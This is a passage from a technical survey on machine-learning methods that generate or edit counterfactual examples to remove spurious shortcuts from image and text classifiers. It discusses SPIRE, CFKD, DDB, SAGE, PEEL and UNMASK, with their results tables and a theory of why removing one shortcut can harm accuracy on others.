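| BERT without new examples | 61.2% |

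Without bias levels, the generated examples added only 1.9 points, so most of the improvement came from requesting examples with little bias rather than from having more data. The first round of training the generator produced more than half of the total gain, and later rounds added 4.7 points. Much of the gain also came from a relatively small number of examples. Accuracy on HANS was already 67.1% with 10,000 generated examples and stopped rising at around 600,000.

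The main weakness is label quality. The shallow model gives a low probability both to correct labels on examples that defy a shortcut and to wrong labels. Low-bias examples are therefore likely to include many mislabeled ones, and the generator may learn to imitate these along with the correctly labeled counterexamples. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some wrong labels get past the filter in step 4. A stricter filter might not help, because a filtering model that relies on the same shortcuts would also reject some correctly labeled counterexamples.

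## Generating and editing images that break the correlation

A counterfactual image is harder to make than a counterfactual sentence. An editor can reverse a review by changing only "great" to "awful", but moving a gull from the sea to a forest requires separating the bird from the water and filling in a believable forest. The earliest method in this section relies on outlines that people had already drawn around the objects, and the later ones use image generators.

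### Moving objects in and out of photographs

*Finding and Fixing Spurious Patterns with Explanations* (Plumb, Ribeiro and Talwalkar, 2021) uses COCO, a collection of photographs with outlined objects. One of its examples is a network that detects tennis rackets. The network found 86.6% of the rackets in photographs that also showed a person, but only 41.2% in photographs without one. When the researchers covered up the people in photographs that showed both a person and a racket, the network's answer changed 63% of the time.

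Their method, SPIRE, runs this test on many pairs of objects, and a user decides which of the strong dependencies are spurious. SPIRE then edits photographs by covering an object with a grey box or inserting an object, and adds them to the training set until the shortcut no longer predicts the label. The table shows the effect on a set of 200 images in which 90% of the rackets appear with a person. The last column is for an earlier method that removes one of the two objects at random.

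| Image shows | Original | After SPIRE | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racket and person | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Racket only | 10 | 90 | 55 |
| Person only | 10 | 90 | 55 |
| Neither | 90 | 90 | 110 |

After SPIRE, half of the images with a person contain a racket, and so do half of the images without a person. After random removal, the shares are 62% and 33%, so a person still predicts a racket.

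SPIRE is also designed to avoid creating new shortcuts. If it only covered people in racket photographs, every grey box would appear with a racket, and the network could learn to use grey boxes to predict rackets. In this example, SPIRE covers the person in 40 photographs and the racket in another 40, so a grey box doesn't help predict the label.

On the full COCO collection, Plumb and colleagues tested about 2,700 pairs of objects and found 29 in which removing one object changed the network's answer about the other at least 40% of the time. They corrected all 29 in a single round. Average precision, a score that penalises both missed and false detections, rose from 46.2 to 47.3 on data where the shortcuts don't help. The score rose much more, from 48.9 to 83.2, in the task of telling runways from streets, which has one strong shortcut because aeroplanes indicate a runway.

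They also found that a strong correlation doesn't always produce a shortcut. For 5 of 13 pairs that they tested separately, the network's accuracy hardly dropped even when the two objects almost always appeared together in training.

### Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation

SPIRE needs to know which features might be shortcuts and how to add or remove them. This is difficult for a feature like lighting or the size of a cell. Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD) uses the classifier itself to find the shortcut. Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, describe the following loop:

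1. Train a classifier, the *student*, on the biased data.
2. Take a training image and choose a different class as the target. An image generator changes the image as little as possible until the student assigns it to the target class.
3. Show the original and the edited image to a *teacher*, which is this method's name for the validator. The teacher decides whether the core feature has really changed.
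4. If it hasn't, add the edited image to the training set under its original label. If it has, discard the edited image.
5. Once all the images have gone through these steps, retrain the student on the enlarged set and return to step 2.

At the end, they keep the student with the highest feedback accuracy, the share of edits that the teacher accepts as real changes of class.

Suppose the student relies on the background and the image shows a gull at sea. The smallest change that makes the student predict "landbird" is to replace the water with land. The teacher still labels the bird a waterbird, so the edited image joins the training set as a waterbird on land, which is a minority group. If the student relied on the bird instead, the generator would have to change the bird to change the prediction. The teacher's label would then change too, so the image would not be added.

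An edited image enters the training set only if the student and the teacher disagree about it. If the teacher is right, the student gets every added image wrong. Comparing an added image with its original shows why, because the two differ only in something that shouldn't affect the label. The error set in Just Train Twice is less specific, since it includes images that the model got wrong for any reason.

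CFKD makes minority images out of majority ones, so it can also fill a group that has no images. It still worked when the shortcut matched the label in every training image. Unlike PEEL, which tests a list of candidate edits, it doesn't need anyone to suggest what the shortcut might be.

Descriptions of the method differ on what happens to the accepted edits. *Towards Fixing Clever-Hans Predictors with Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation* (Bender, Anders and colleagues, 2023) adds them along with the rejected edits, under the new label. The 2025 paper does the same in its text, but its formal algorithm adds only the rejected edits. Delzer and Bender explain that accepted edits usually fall into majority groups, so adding them would make the imbalance worse.

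### How the generator finds a meaningful change

The easiest way to change a classifier's prediction is to add a faint noise pattern that people can't see. The teacher would reject such an edit, and the image would enter the training set, but training on it would not reduce the student's reliance on backgrounds. The generator therefore has to produce changes that look like real variation in the data.

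CFKD uses a generator called SCE, which some of the same researchers introduced in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* (2025). SCE repeatedly adjusts the image in the direction that most raises the target class's score, and passes each adjustment through a diffusion model, a network that has learned to turn noise into realistic images. It has three further mechanisms:

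- It follows a smoothed copy of the student, because the student's own gradients often lead to dead ends. With smoothing switched off, SCE almost never managed to flip the classifier.
- It limits each edit to a single feature.
- When it makes several edits of one image, it blocks the directions it has already used. If the first edit changes the background, the next has to change something else, so one image can expose several shortcuts.

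In the 2023 version, the generator continued until the student gave the target class a probability of 0.8, because images on the student's decision boundary, at 0.5, would hardly have changed the student.

Bender and colleagues ran CFKD with three other generators to test how much the choice of generator matters. The table gives *average group accuracy*, the mean of the four groups' accuracies, in per cent.

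| Dataset | Original student | With ACE | With DiME | With FastDiME | With SCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 51.1 | 51.1 | 51.1 | 88.1 | 94.5 |
| Smiling | 51.4 | 79.4 | 62.1 | 60.6 | 79.6 |
| Camelyon17 | 55.3 | 55.3 | 48.4 | 50.8 | 78.7 |

Only SCE worked on all three datasets. Some generators tend to edit features that cover few pixels, which may be why ACE did well on Smiling, where the shortcut is a small copyright tag, but failed on Square, where the shortcut is the whole background. A generator can also fail by changing both the core feature and the shortcut, for example by turning a waterbird on water into a landbird on land. The teacher accepts this edit, but the minority groups stay as small as before.

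### Results of CFKD

The main experiment covers five datasets:

- **Square**: artificial images of a square, with the square's brightness as the core feature and the background's brightness as the shortcut.
- **Smiling**: CelebA faces, smiling or not, with the opacity of an added copyright tag as the shortcut.
- **Blond**: the usual CelebA hair colour task, with gender as the shortcut.
- **Camelyon17**: tissue samples with or without cancer, with differences between hospitals as the shortcut.
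- **Follicles**: follicles from rat ovaries, which are either "primordial" or "growing". The number of cell layers decides the label, but growing follicles are usually bigger. Size alone would classify 82% of the 1,507 images correctly.

For the first four, Bender and colleagues used 1,000 images and set the correlation to 0.96, where 1 means that the minority groups are empty. If this is the ordinary correlation coefficient and the classes are balanced, only about 20 of the images break the correlation.

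| Dataset | Original student | Untargeted edits (DiffAug) | Group DRO | Last-layer retraining (DFR) | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 51.1 | 54.9 | 61.3 | 52.1 | 78.6 | 78.6 | **94.5** |
| Smiling | 51.3 | 63.1 | 56.3 | 53.0 | 65.9 | 68.7 | **79.6** |
| Blond | 72.7 | 72.7 | 73.0 | 77.5 | 74.4 | 74.5 | **79.1** |
| Camelyon17 | 55.3 | 55.3 | 72.6 | 71.9 | 72.1 | **81.3** | 78.7 |
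| Follicles | 65.9 | 65.9 | 79.2 | 73.3 | 76.6 | 79.8 | **83.9** |

(P-ClArC and RR-ClArC look for the direction in the network's internal activations that corresponds to the shortcut. P-ClArC removes that direction, and RR-ClArC retrains the network with a penalty for relying on it.)

CFKD came first on every dataset except Camelyon17, where RR-ClArC beat it by 2.6 points. The untargeted edits came from the same diffusion model but weren't based on the student's weaknesses. They had no effect on three of the datasets, so the extra images alone don't explain CFKD's gains.

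Average group accuracy can hide low accuracy in one group. For example, the average would be 78.7% if three groups were at 100% and the fourth was at about 15%. The figures are therefore not comparable with the worst-group accuracies in other papers. The table also has no measure of spread. This omission matters most for Blond, where CFKD led by only 1.6 points.

Both sides of this comparison had information that a real project would usually lack. Bender and colleagues gave the rival methods perfect group labels. CFKD had no group labels, but in most runs its teacher was an *oracle*, a second network trained on additional data without the correlation. In 2023, Bender and colleagues pointed out that an oracle is useful only for experiments, because anyone with such data should train the classifier on it directly.

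The oracle may also teach the student about more than the chosen shortcut. CFKD improved the student even when the training data contained no correlation between that shortcut and the label. Bender and colleagues infer that the student learned about other, unknown shortcuts from the oracle. This would be a benefit, but some of the gains in the table may then come from the oracle's better training data.

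CFKD helped less when the network had already been trained on many tissue images. On Camelyon17, it improved a small network trained from scratch by 23.4 points. It improved UNI, a large model pretrained on tissue images, by 4.6 points when only the last layer was trained and by 2.7 points when the whole network was trained.

### Does the teacher have to be an oracle?

Bender and colleagues compared four teachers on Square, using a weaker correlation of 0.6 and a single round:

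- the oracle;
- a person, who looked at each original beside its edited copy and chose whether to add the copy or discard it;
- a mask teacher, a program that knows which pixels belong to the core feature and adds the copy if more of the change lies outside them than inside;
- a random teacher, which adds or discards each copy with equal probability.

The first three all improved the student, and the oracle improved it most. The random teacher reduced the student to guessing. Bender and colleagues conclude that the benefit comes from the teacher's knowledge rather than from having more images. That seems right, although a random teacher also fills the training set with false accepts, which are images that keep the old label even though the core feature changed.

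The human result is encouraging, but the person only had to see whether a square's brightness had changed. Bender and colleagues provided some evidence from harder images in 2023. They found that human teachers and the oracle had similar effects on CelebA faces, where a change in brightness was the shortcut. They also had a person judge 100 edited follicles in each of three rounds. Before the feedback, the generator turned one type of follicle into the other by changing its size, and afterwards it changed the cell layers. They had no unbiased follicle data at the time, so they could not measure how much accuracy improved.

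### Diffusion Driven Balancing

Other methods generate images once and use no teacher. Yazdan Parast, Azam and Akhtar, in *DDB* (2025), reverse the kind of edit that CFKD looks for. CFKD keeps the gull and changes the background, so the label stays the same. Diffusion Driven Balancing (DDB) keeps the background and redraws the bird, so the label changes. Both can produce a waterbird on land, and DDB does it as follows:

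1. Train a first model and select the images in each class with the lowest loss. These mostly fit the shortcut.
2. Learn a new word for each class from 20 to 40 example images, so that the image generator Stable Diffusion can draw, say, a typical waterbird on request.
3. Find the core object with a segmentation model, which marks the pixels that match a description such as "bird".
4. Have Stable Diffusion redraw only those pixels as the other class.
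5. Filter the results and retrain the first model on the original and new images, with extra weight on the new ones.

The filter applies two tests, both using the first model. Suppose the generator has redrawn a landbird as a waterbird. The image passes the first test if the probability the model assigns to "landbird" is lower than the average it assigns to real landbirds. If the probability is still high, the edit has probably failed.

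The second test asks whether the redrawn pixels support the new label. For each pixel $k$, it computes an attribution score called the *integrated gradient*,

$$\text{IG}_k=(x'_k-x_k)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f_{\text{new}}\big(x+\alpha(x'-x)\big)}{\partial x'_k}\,d\alpha,$$

where $x$ is the original image, $x'$ the edited one and $f_{\text{new}}$ the model's score for the new class. Summed over all pixels, this equals the total change in the score. DDB sums it over the redrawn region only and keeps the image if the result exceeds a threshold.

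The first test can delete the counterexamples that would be most useful for training the model. If the generator draws a perfect gull in a forest, a model that relies heavily on the background may still assign a very high probability to "landbird", and the test then deletes the image. CFKD keeps such images because the teacher and the model disagree about them. DDB can't do the same because it has no teacher to distinguish a failed edit from a good one that the model misclassifies.

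The filter still helped overall. It removed 38% of the new images on Waterbirds, 59% on CelebA and 54% on MetaShift, a set of cat and dog photographs. In MetaShift's training images, cats appear with beds and sofas and dogs with benches and bikes, while all the test images show shelves. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent, with average accuracy in brackets where available.

| | Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift |
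|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 74.6 (90.2) | 42.2 (96.0) | 67.0 (73.9) |
| DDB without the filter | 91.3 | 81.7 | 80.6 |
| DDB | 93.0 (93.6) | 85.8 (87.3) | 81.2 (81.3) |

Most of the deleted images were obvious failures. Many of the dogs were too small to redraw, and some people in CelebA were bald or wore hats, so the segmentation model couldn't find any hair.

The Waterbirds result of 93.0% depends on a lucky or well-tuned choice of the number of example images in step 2. Yazdan Parast and colleagues got this result with 30 images, but 89.9% with 20 and 90.3% with 40. Their reported standard deviation of 0.1 points covers only repeated retraining, not the generation of new images.

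The loss-based selection in step 1 also did not always matter. On Waterbirds, Yazdan Parast and colleagues used nearly every waterbird in the training set. Non-blond men and women are about equally common in CelebA, so 5,125 of the 12,000 non-blond people selected were women, whom the method treats as a minority group. DDB needs no group labels for the training set, but the researchers tuned its settings on a validation set with group labels.

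### SAGE

*SAGE* (Luo, Zhao and Liu, 2026) uses no group labels. It first converts every training image into a vector with CLIP, a general-purpose image encoder, and clusters the vectors within each class. Images with similar backgrounds tend to share a cluster, so a small cluster of waterbirds may contain the images that show them on land.

They then fine-tune Stable Diffusion with a new word for each cluster, merge words that turn out to mean nearly the same thing, and generate two sets of images:

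- **A training set** as large as the original, in which small clusters get more images. The number for each merged cluster is proportional to $1/N$, where $N$ is its number of real images. With one cluster of 25 images and another of 500, about 95% of the new images would come from the smaller one.
- **A balanced set** with the same number of images for every merged cluster.

A classifier trains on the original data and the first set together, then its last layer retrains on the balanced set. SAGE does not check individual images, so its only selection rule is to favour rare clusters. Some clusters may be rare because of an unusual pose or lighting rather than the shortcut.

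Luo and colleagues checked whether the clusters matched the shortcut by measuring the percentage of images that had the most common shortcut value in their cluster. It was 93.7% for Waterbirds, 98.2% for CelebA and 72.5% for MetaShift. The CelebA result is the most impressive because putting each class into a single cluster would give only 58% there, compared with 86% on Waterbirds and 63% on MetaShift.

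The table shows worst-group accuracy with different parts of the method.

| | Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 73.2 | 44.6 | 64.2 |
| Generated training set only | 77.5 | 49.8 | 70.3 |
| Last layer retrained on real images, balanced by cluster | 80.8 | 69.0 | 67.9 |
| Last layer retrained on generated images, balanced by cluster | 85.9 | 79.5 | 73.4 |
| Full SAGE | 89.5 | 85.7 | 79.1 |

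The third and fourth rows use the same clusters and the same number of images. Generated images beat rebalanced real ones by 5 to 11 points, so generation helps beyond reweighting. Full SAGE uses no group labels and comes close to DDB on CelebA, but is 3.5 points behind it on Waterbirds.

The evidence for favouring rare clusters is weaker. With the generated training set alone, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 77.5% when rare clusters were favoured, 76.1% with equal numbers per cluster and 75.6% with the original proportions. Adding a quarter as many images lowered it to 65.9%, well below standard training. When results vary this much, a difference of one or two points is hard to interpret. Luo and colleagues did not measure how often the generated images show the right class.

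### What the methods cost

| | Labels and masks | Generator | Human work |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPIRE | Outlines of the objects | None | Deciding which dependencies are spurious |
| CFKD | No group labels | Diffusion model for the type of image | One judgement per edited image |
| DDB | Group labels for validation; automatic masks | Stable Diffusion with a new word per class | Naming the core object |
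| SAGE | Class labels only | Stable Diffusion, fine-tuned on the dataset | Almost none |

SPIRE takes little work if the outlines already exist, but a lot if people have to draw them for the whole dataset. Plumb and colleagues also tried a version that only needs labels for whether a person is present, and edits the network's internal representation instead of the picture. On tennis rackets, it worked about as well as the original method.

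CFKD takes the most human time when no oracle is available. With an oracle, the 2023 experiments on CelebA used 500 edited images per round for up to 5 rounds, or up to 12 when the correlation was perfect. At ten seconds per image, a person would need about 7 hours for 5 rounds and 17 for 12. Bender and colleagues also tried grouping similar edits so that an expert could reject a whole cluster at once, which is faster but depends on the clusters being clean. The work also grows with the number of classes, because each edit tests only the change from one class to another. With ten classes, each image would need nine edits to cover every alternative.

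DDB and SAGE replace human time with computing time. The DDB preprint, *Leveraging Text-to-Image Generation for Handling Spurious Correlation* (Yazdan Parast, Azam and Akhtar, 2025), reports that making and scoring the images took one hour for Waterbirds and five hours for CelebA on an A100 graphics processor. SAGE took about 17 hours for Waterbirds and 152 hours for CelebA on a less powerful processor, nearly all of it for fine-tuning the generator.

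These savings depend on a generator that can already depict the classes accurately. Stable Diffusion's training data included many gulls but probably few rat follicles, and the segmentation model used with it would have to find a layer of cells from a text description. In its only medical test, on photographs of skin lesions, SAGE achieved an AUC of 0.58, compared with 0.39 for standard training and 0.5 for guessing. For specialised images like these, paying an expert to judge the edits may still be safer.

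## Choosing which shortcut to remove next when there are several

Most of the experiments so far had only one shortcut to remove. Real data often contain several, and removing one can make a model rely more on another. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2022) named this problem after the arcade game in which another mole pops up whenever the player hits one.

The UrbanCars dataset was built to measure how much a model relies on two shortcuts, the background and a second object. Each image shows a car in the centre, a scene behind it and the second object on the right. The model has to tell city cars, such as sedans and hatchbacks, from country cars, such as trucks and vans. City cars mostly appear in places like alleys, next to objects like fire hydrants. Country cars mostly appear on forest or field roads, next to animals like cows. The background and the object each match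 the car type in 95% of the training images, independently of each other. In 4.75% of the images only the background does not match, in another 4.75% only the object does not, and in 0.25% neither does, which is 20 images in a training set of 8,000.

Worst-group accuracy can hide the problem because the worst group is usually one in which both shortcuts mislead, and a model can improve there while getting worse on images in which only one misleads. Li and colleagues therefore report accuracy on the usual mix of images and how much it changes when the background, the object or both mislead. All figures are in percentage points.

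| Method | Usual mix | Only background misleads | Only object misleads | Both mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 97.6 | −15.3 | −11.2 | −69.2 |
| Group DRO with background labels | 96.0 | −4.2 | −26.9 | −56.5 |
| Group DRO with object labels | 95.7 | −31.4 | −0.5 | −54.9 |
| Group DRO with both | 91.6 | −10.9 | −3.6 | −16.4 |
| JTT, first model trained for 1 pass | 95.9 | −8.1 | −13.3 | −40.1 |
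| JTT, first model trained for 2 passes | 94.6 | −23.3 | −5.3 | −52.1 |
| Last Layer Ensemble | 96.7 | −2.1 | −2.7 | −5.9 |

With labels for only one shortcut, group DRO nearly removed reliance on it but more than doubled the loss from the other. Cutting the groups to equal size had an even stronger effect, widening the background gap to 60.2 points with object labels.

Just Train Twice (JTT) trains without shortcut labels, and which gap it widened depended on how long its first model trained. After one pass of standard training, a model's answers matched the background in 82.6% of the validation images and the object in 60.6% (chance is 50%). Its mistakes were therefore mainly images with a misleading background, and upweighting them shifted the reliance to the object. When the first model trained for two passes, the reliance shifted to the background instead. Li and colleagues attribute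 this to the object's growing influence during the second pass. But by then the answers matched the background and the object about equally often, so their explanation fits the first result better than the second. Lim and colleagues found a similar limit in their measure of how easily a network learns a feature. When there are several shortcuts, the measure can't detect one that the network learns after another.

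Li and colleagues also looked for the effect on ImageNet, where many training photographs of cartons have a watermark in Chinese characters. Adding a similar watermark to every validation image lowered a standard network's accuracy from 76.1% to 49.4%. But it raised accuracy on cartons by 30 points after standard training and by 36 points after training on images with altered textures or backgrounds. This suggests that removing the other shortcuts made networks rely more on the watermark. The UrbanCars results are much stronger evidence, however, because ImageNet has only 50 validation photographs per class, so the 6-point difference amounts to three photographs.

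Li and colleagues' method, Last Layer Ensemble, trains a separate last layer on each kind of edited image and another on the unedited ones. A small classifier estimates which kind of edit a new image resembles and weights the last layers accordingly. They keep the layers separate because edits can interfere with each other. For example, changing an image's texture can make a watermark stand out more. The method worked well on UrbanCars, but it requires knowing all the shortcuts in advance.

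### Why removing one shortcut can do harm

Li and colleagues called for a theory of this effect, and Alavi proposed one in November 2026. It uses the linear model from the first section, in which a feature that agrees with the label with probability $p$ has salience $s=\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. For each example, the model adds the saliences of the features that point to the correct label and subtracts the saliences of those that point to the wrong label.

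To *cover* a shortcut means to train on edited copies in which it varies at random. If every training input is such a copy, the shortcut's salience drops to zero and the other saliences stay the same. When the core feature is right, the *margin* of an example is therefore

$$M=s_{\text{core}}+\sum_{\text{uncovered, right}}s_j-\sum_{\text{uncovered, wrong}}s_j,$$

and the model classifies the example correctly if $M$ is positive.

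Suppose the core feature is right 75% of the time, the first shortcut 90% and the second 80%. Their saliences are 1.10, 2.20 and 1.39. The table gives each group's margin for each set of shortcuts the training data covers.

| Group | Neither covered | First covered | Second covered | Both covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither shortcut misleads | +4.68 | +2.48 | +3.30 | +1.10 |
| Only the first misleads | +0.29 | +2.48 | −1.10 | +1.10 |
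| Only the second misleads | +1.91 | −0.29 | +3.30 | +1.10 |
| Both mislead | −2.48 | −0.29 | −1.10 | +1.10 |

At first, the model misclassifies only the group in which both shortcuts mislead. Where only the second misleads, the first points to the right answer and outweighs it, so the margin is 1.10 + 2.20 − 1.39 = +1.91. Covering the first shortcut removes the 2.20 and leaves −0.29, so the model now misclassifies this group too. In general, covering a shortcut makes the model start misclassifying a group if the shortcut was helping there and its salience was at least as large as the group's margin.

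Worst-group accuracy still can't fall. The examples with the lowest margin are always those in which every uncovered shortcut points to the wrong label. Their margin equals the core feature's salience minus the saliences of all uncovered shortcuts. Covering another shortcut removes one of the subtracted terms, so the lowest margin rises, in the example from −2.48 to −0.29 and then to +1.10.

This guarantee does not ensure higher worst-group accuracy, because the lowest margin can rise without becoming positive. Covering only the first shortcut leaves worst-group accuracy at zero and increases the number of misclassified groups from one to two, so the model does worse on balanced data.

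It isn't always necessary to cover every shortcut. The model classifies every group correctly once the core feature's salience exceeds the total salience of the uncovered shortcuts, and covering the most salient ones first is the quickest way to reach that point. If the second shortcut were right only 70% of the time, its salience would be 0.85, and covering the first would be enough.

The same rule applies when all features predict the training labels perfectly and training finds the max-margin solution, except that a feature's salience is then the square of its magnitude.

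Alavi checked the theory by fitting linear models to simulated data. When every training input was an edited copy, 98.4% of the predicted drops in group accuracy occurred. When only half were edited copies, 34.6% occurred, because the covered shortcuts still had some influence.

### How PEEL ranks shortcuts

Alavi's procedure, PEEL (Propose–Edit–Evaluate–Learn), is meant to find the most salient shortcuts and keep going until none are left:

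1. Train a model by standard training and draw up a list of candidate edits, such as replacing the background.
2. Apply each edit to held-out inputs and measure how far it moves the model's score on average. The score is the difference between the model's outputs for the two classes, before it converts them to probabilities.
3. Do the same with edits known to be irrelevant, such as mirroring the image or slightly changing its colours. Keep the candidates that move the score significantly more than the strongest irrelevant edit.
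4. Check a sample of each remaining kind of edit for wrong labels, and drop those that often change the core feature.
5. Retrain the model on copies in which all the shortcuts found so far vary at random.
6. Return to step 2 with the new model, and stop when no new candidate passes.

In the linear model, randomising a shortcut reverses it half the time, and each reversal moves the score by twice the shortcut's salience, so the average movement equals the salience. Covering a shortcut doesn't change the order of the others, so always covering the strongest candidate removes the shortcuts in order of salience. In most experiments, Alavi saved time by covering all the passing candidates in the same round.

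A simpler method would rank shortcuts by how often editing them changes the model's prediction. This can miss shortcuts that support the same prediction. Suppose the core feature has a salience of 1.0, each of two shortcuts has 0.8, and all three agree in every image. Their sum, the model's score, is 2.6. Reversing either shortcut alone lowers the score to 1.0, which doesn't change the prediction. But reversing both lowers it to −0.6, and the model misclassifies the image. PEEL would detect both shortcuts, because each reversal moves the score by 1.6.

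Alavi tested this on images of cats and dogs with eight artificial shortcuts, each of which matched the label 95% of the time. Randomising one shortcut changed at most 1.3% of the predictions. By counting changed predictions, Alavi found no shortcuts in three of five runs, one in the fourth and all eight in the fifth. By measuring the score instead, Alavi found all eight in every run, within two or three rounds. Worst-group accuracy was then 71.2%, about the same as when Alavi covered all eight from the start (68.6%).

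In the same data, training a network to ignore some shortcuts did not teach it to ignore the rest. Alavi covered four of the eight shortcuts, and worst-group accuracy stayed at zero. On groups where only uncovered shortcuts were misleading, average accuracy fell from 89.7% to 47.3%.

### Tests with four and two shortcuts

To test the theory on a deep network, Alavi used the four-shortcut version of this task described in the section on reweighting. Alavi trained on all 16 combinations of covered shortcuts and measured how covering each additional shortcut affected each group's accuracy. Of 512 such comparisons, 72.5% showed a significant change, and 97.6% of these changes were in the predicted direction. When the newly covered shortcut had been helping and another still misled the model, accuracy fell by 32.7 points on average.

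Accuracy fell by 8.5 points when another shortcut was covered in groups whose only misleading shortcuts were already covered, contrary to the prediction that this would make no difference. This is probably because the animals are hard to recognise in these small images, and the network had needed the remaining shortcuts to classify some of them correctly.

PEEL found all four shortcuts in every run and reached a worst-group accuracy of 71.3%. Accuracy on ordinary data fell from 99.2% to 73.4% because the shortcuts helped there. Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often the shortcuts will cause wrong predictions when the model is in use.

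The second test used real photographs. Alavi made a version of Waterbirds with a semi-transparent watermark as a second shortcut. The background matched the bird in 95% of the training images, and the watermark matched it in 90%. Covering only the background lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on images where only the watermark mismatched the bird. Covering only the watermark lowered accuracy from 91.9% to 86.2% on images where only the background mismatched the bird. Both drops fit the theory but are much smaller than the average drop of 32.7 points on the cats and dogs, probably because this network was pretrained on ImageNet and could recognise the birds well.

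Worst-group accuracy was 66.5% with standard training, 85.8% with only the watermark covered, 93.4% with only the background covered and 98.2% with both covered. PEEL found both shortcuts in the first round.

How much of the network needs retraining depends on what it has already learned. On the Waterbirds images, retraining only the last layer reached 95.7%, which suggests that the network had learned the core feature but gave it too little weight. The network for the cat and dog images had trained from scratch on images full of shortcuts, and retraining only its last layer reached just 19.0%.

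On the standard benchmarks, PEEL reached 94.0% on Waterbirds, compared with 92.2% for last-layer retraining with group labels, and 94.1% on UrbanCars, compared with 86.9%. On UrbanCars, none of the three gaps was larger than about two points. JTT again reduced one gap and widened another, although its worst-group accuracy rose from 20.0% to 71.2%.

These comparisons favour PEEL in two ways. Alavi had the separate layers of each image and could swap a background without changing the bird or car, which is impossible with ordinary photographs. Alavi also did not tune the competing methods. Group DRO, for example, reached only 86.3% on Waterbirds, compared with the 91.4% that Liu and colleagues reported.

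The benchmarks are also a weak test of whether repeated rounds help. On Waterbirds and UrbanCars, PEEL found every shortcut in the first round, and the second round only confirmed that no other candidate mattered.

### Finding candidates in the model's mistakes

PEEL depends on its list of candidates, because it can't cover a shortcut that nobody put on the list. Alavi's second version, MD-PEEL (for "mistake-driven"), builds the list from the model's own mistakes:

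1. For each class, collect up to 200 held-out images that the model gets wrong or nearly wrong, and 500 training images that it classifies correctly with the most confidence.
2. Have a vision-language model describe both sets, and find the concepts that are more common in one than in the other.
3. Have a language model turn these differences into hypotheses, such as "waterfront scenes are more common among the landbirds the model gets wrong". Discard those about the object itself.
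4. For each hypothesis, remove the suspected feature from images that the model classifies confidently or add it to difficult ones, and measure how far the score moves.
5. Retrain on copies in which the confirmed features vary.

The first step works well when the shortcut causes many errors. On Waterbirds, 93% of the difficult landbird images had a water background, while almost none of the confidently classified ones did. The step didn't need class labels. Selecting images on which the model had low confidence or disagreed with a second model led to the same confirmed edits in all nine runs that tested this.

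Choosing the irrelevant edits for comparison is harder than in PEEL. The confidently classified images have extreme scores, so almost any large edit lowers their scores. Alavi at first compared the candidates with slight changes in brightness and sharpness, but even replacing a background with another of the same type passed in 10 of 30 tests. Adding a same-type background replacement to the comparison as a placebo solved this without changing the final set of edits in any run.

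Alavi then made the edits in two ways, and the results differ so much that they are best treated separately. In the first, a language model matched each hypothesis to a ready-made edit from the benchmark, such as swapping the background, or labelled it as having no match. In the second, an image generator made the edits from a text description and another model checked them. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent.

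| | Standard training | Ready-made edits | Generated edits | Best method with group labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds with watermark | 66.5 | 98.0 | 78.9 | 89.6 |
| Waterbirds | 74.1 | 93.5 | 80.0 | 92.2 |
| UrbanCars | 20.0 | 94.1 | 72.0 | 86.9 |
| CelebA | 44.8 | none available | 42.8 | 89.9 |
| Spawrious, one-to-one | 55.1 | none available | 73.2 | 80.1 |
| Spawrious, many-to-many | 34.1 | none available | 46.5 | 44.1 |

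With ready-made edits, MD-PEEL did about as well as PEEL with a hand-written list. This shows that a model's mistakes can be used to choose the right edit from the three available, but not that the method can invent one. In the first round, the test in step 4 rejected none of the 89 hypotheses that had a matching edit, so all the filtering happened when the language model decided that the others had no match.

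One run, on Waterbirds with the watermark, provides direct evidence for repeating the search. The first search found only the background, and worst-group accuracy rose to 93.5%. Once the background was covered, the next search found the watermark, and accuracy rose to 98.1%. The other four runs found both shortcuts at once.

A single round of generated edits helped on five of the six datasets. Compared with other methods, the edits worked best on the many-to-many version of Spawrious, where reweighting has no suitable counterexamples. But they did worse on Waterbirds and UrbanCars than an earlier method, ShortcutProbe, which reached 85.6% and 88.5%. ShortcutProbe adjusts only the last layer and needs no group labels.

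The editor was the weak point. In Alavi's first discovery run, it almost never damaged the bird or car, but only 14% to 43% of the accepted edits changed the type of background. It also could not reliably add or remove a watermark. On UrbanCars, worst-group accuracy ranged from 64.8% to 76.8% across runs, so the choice of hypotheses mattered too.

On CelebA, the method correctly identified gender as a possible shortcut, but the image editor often changed the person's hair colour or identity along with their gender. In one run, the label check therefore removed the direct gender edit and left only the edits involving beards and sports stadiums. Training on those edits lowered worst-group accuracy to 35.0%. In the other two runs, no edits remained, so the procedure returned the original model.

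Alavi also tried to do without descriptions by training a second network to generate edits that change the classifier's output. This never improved on standard training by more than the variation between runs. Even with a validator that made no mistakes, the network never learned to swap the whole background. For now, the list of candidates has to come from people or from models that can describe images.

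### Proposing and testing shortcuts in text

In text, it is easier to check whether a shortcut is present, because a short program can often do it. UNMASK, which Ravuru and Srivastava introduced in August 2026, has a language model write these programs:

1. GPT-4o reads small batches of training examples without their labels. It proposes superficial patterns and writes a rule in code for each, such as whether the hypothesis contains a negation word.
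2. A second language model checks that the code matches the description, and the procedure removes duplicates.
3. A statistical test keeps the rules that predict a label in one part of the data and again in a part held out for confirmation.
4. A screening step looks at examples in which the pattern is present but the associated label is wrong. If the classifier chooses that label unusually often, the rule stays in.
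5. GPT-4o edits examples to remove the pattern without changing the correct label. The classifier counts as using the shortcut if its probability for the associated label falls significantly, by more than 3 points on average.

For natural language inference on MNLI, GPT-4o proposed 625 patterns, and 172 remained after duplicates and faulty rules were removed. Ravuru and Srivastava tested the ten that scored best on strength of association, frequency and reliability in predicting the label.

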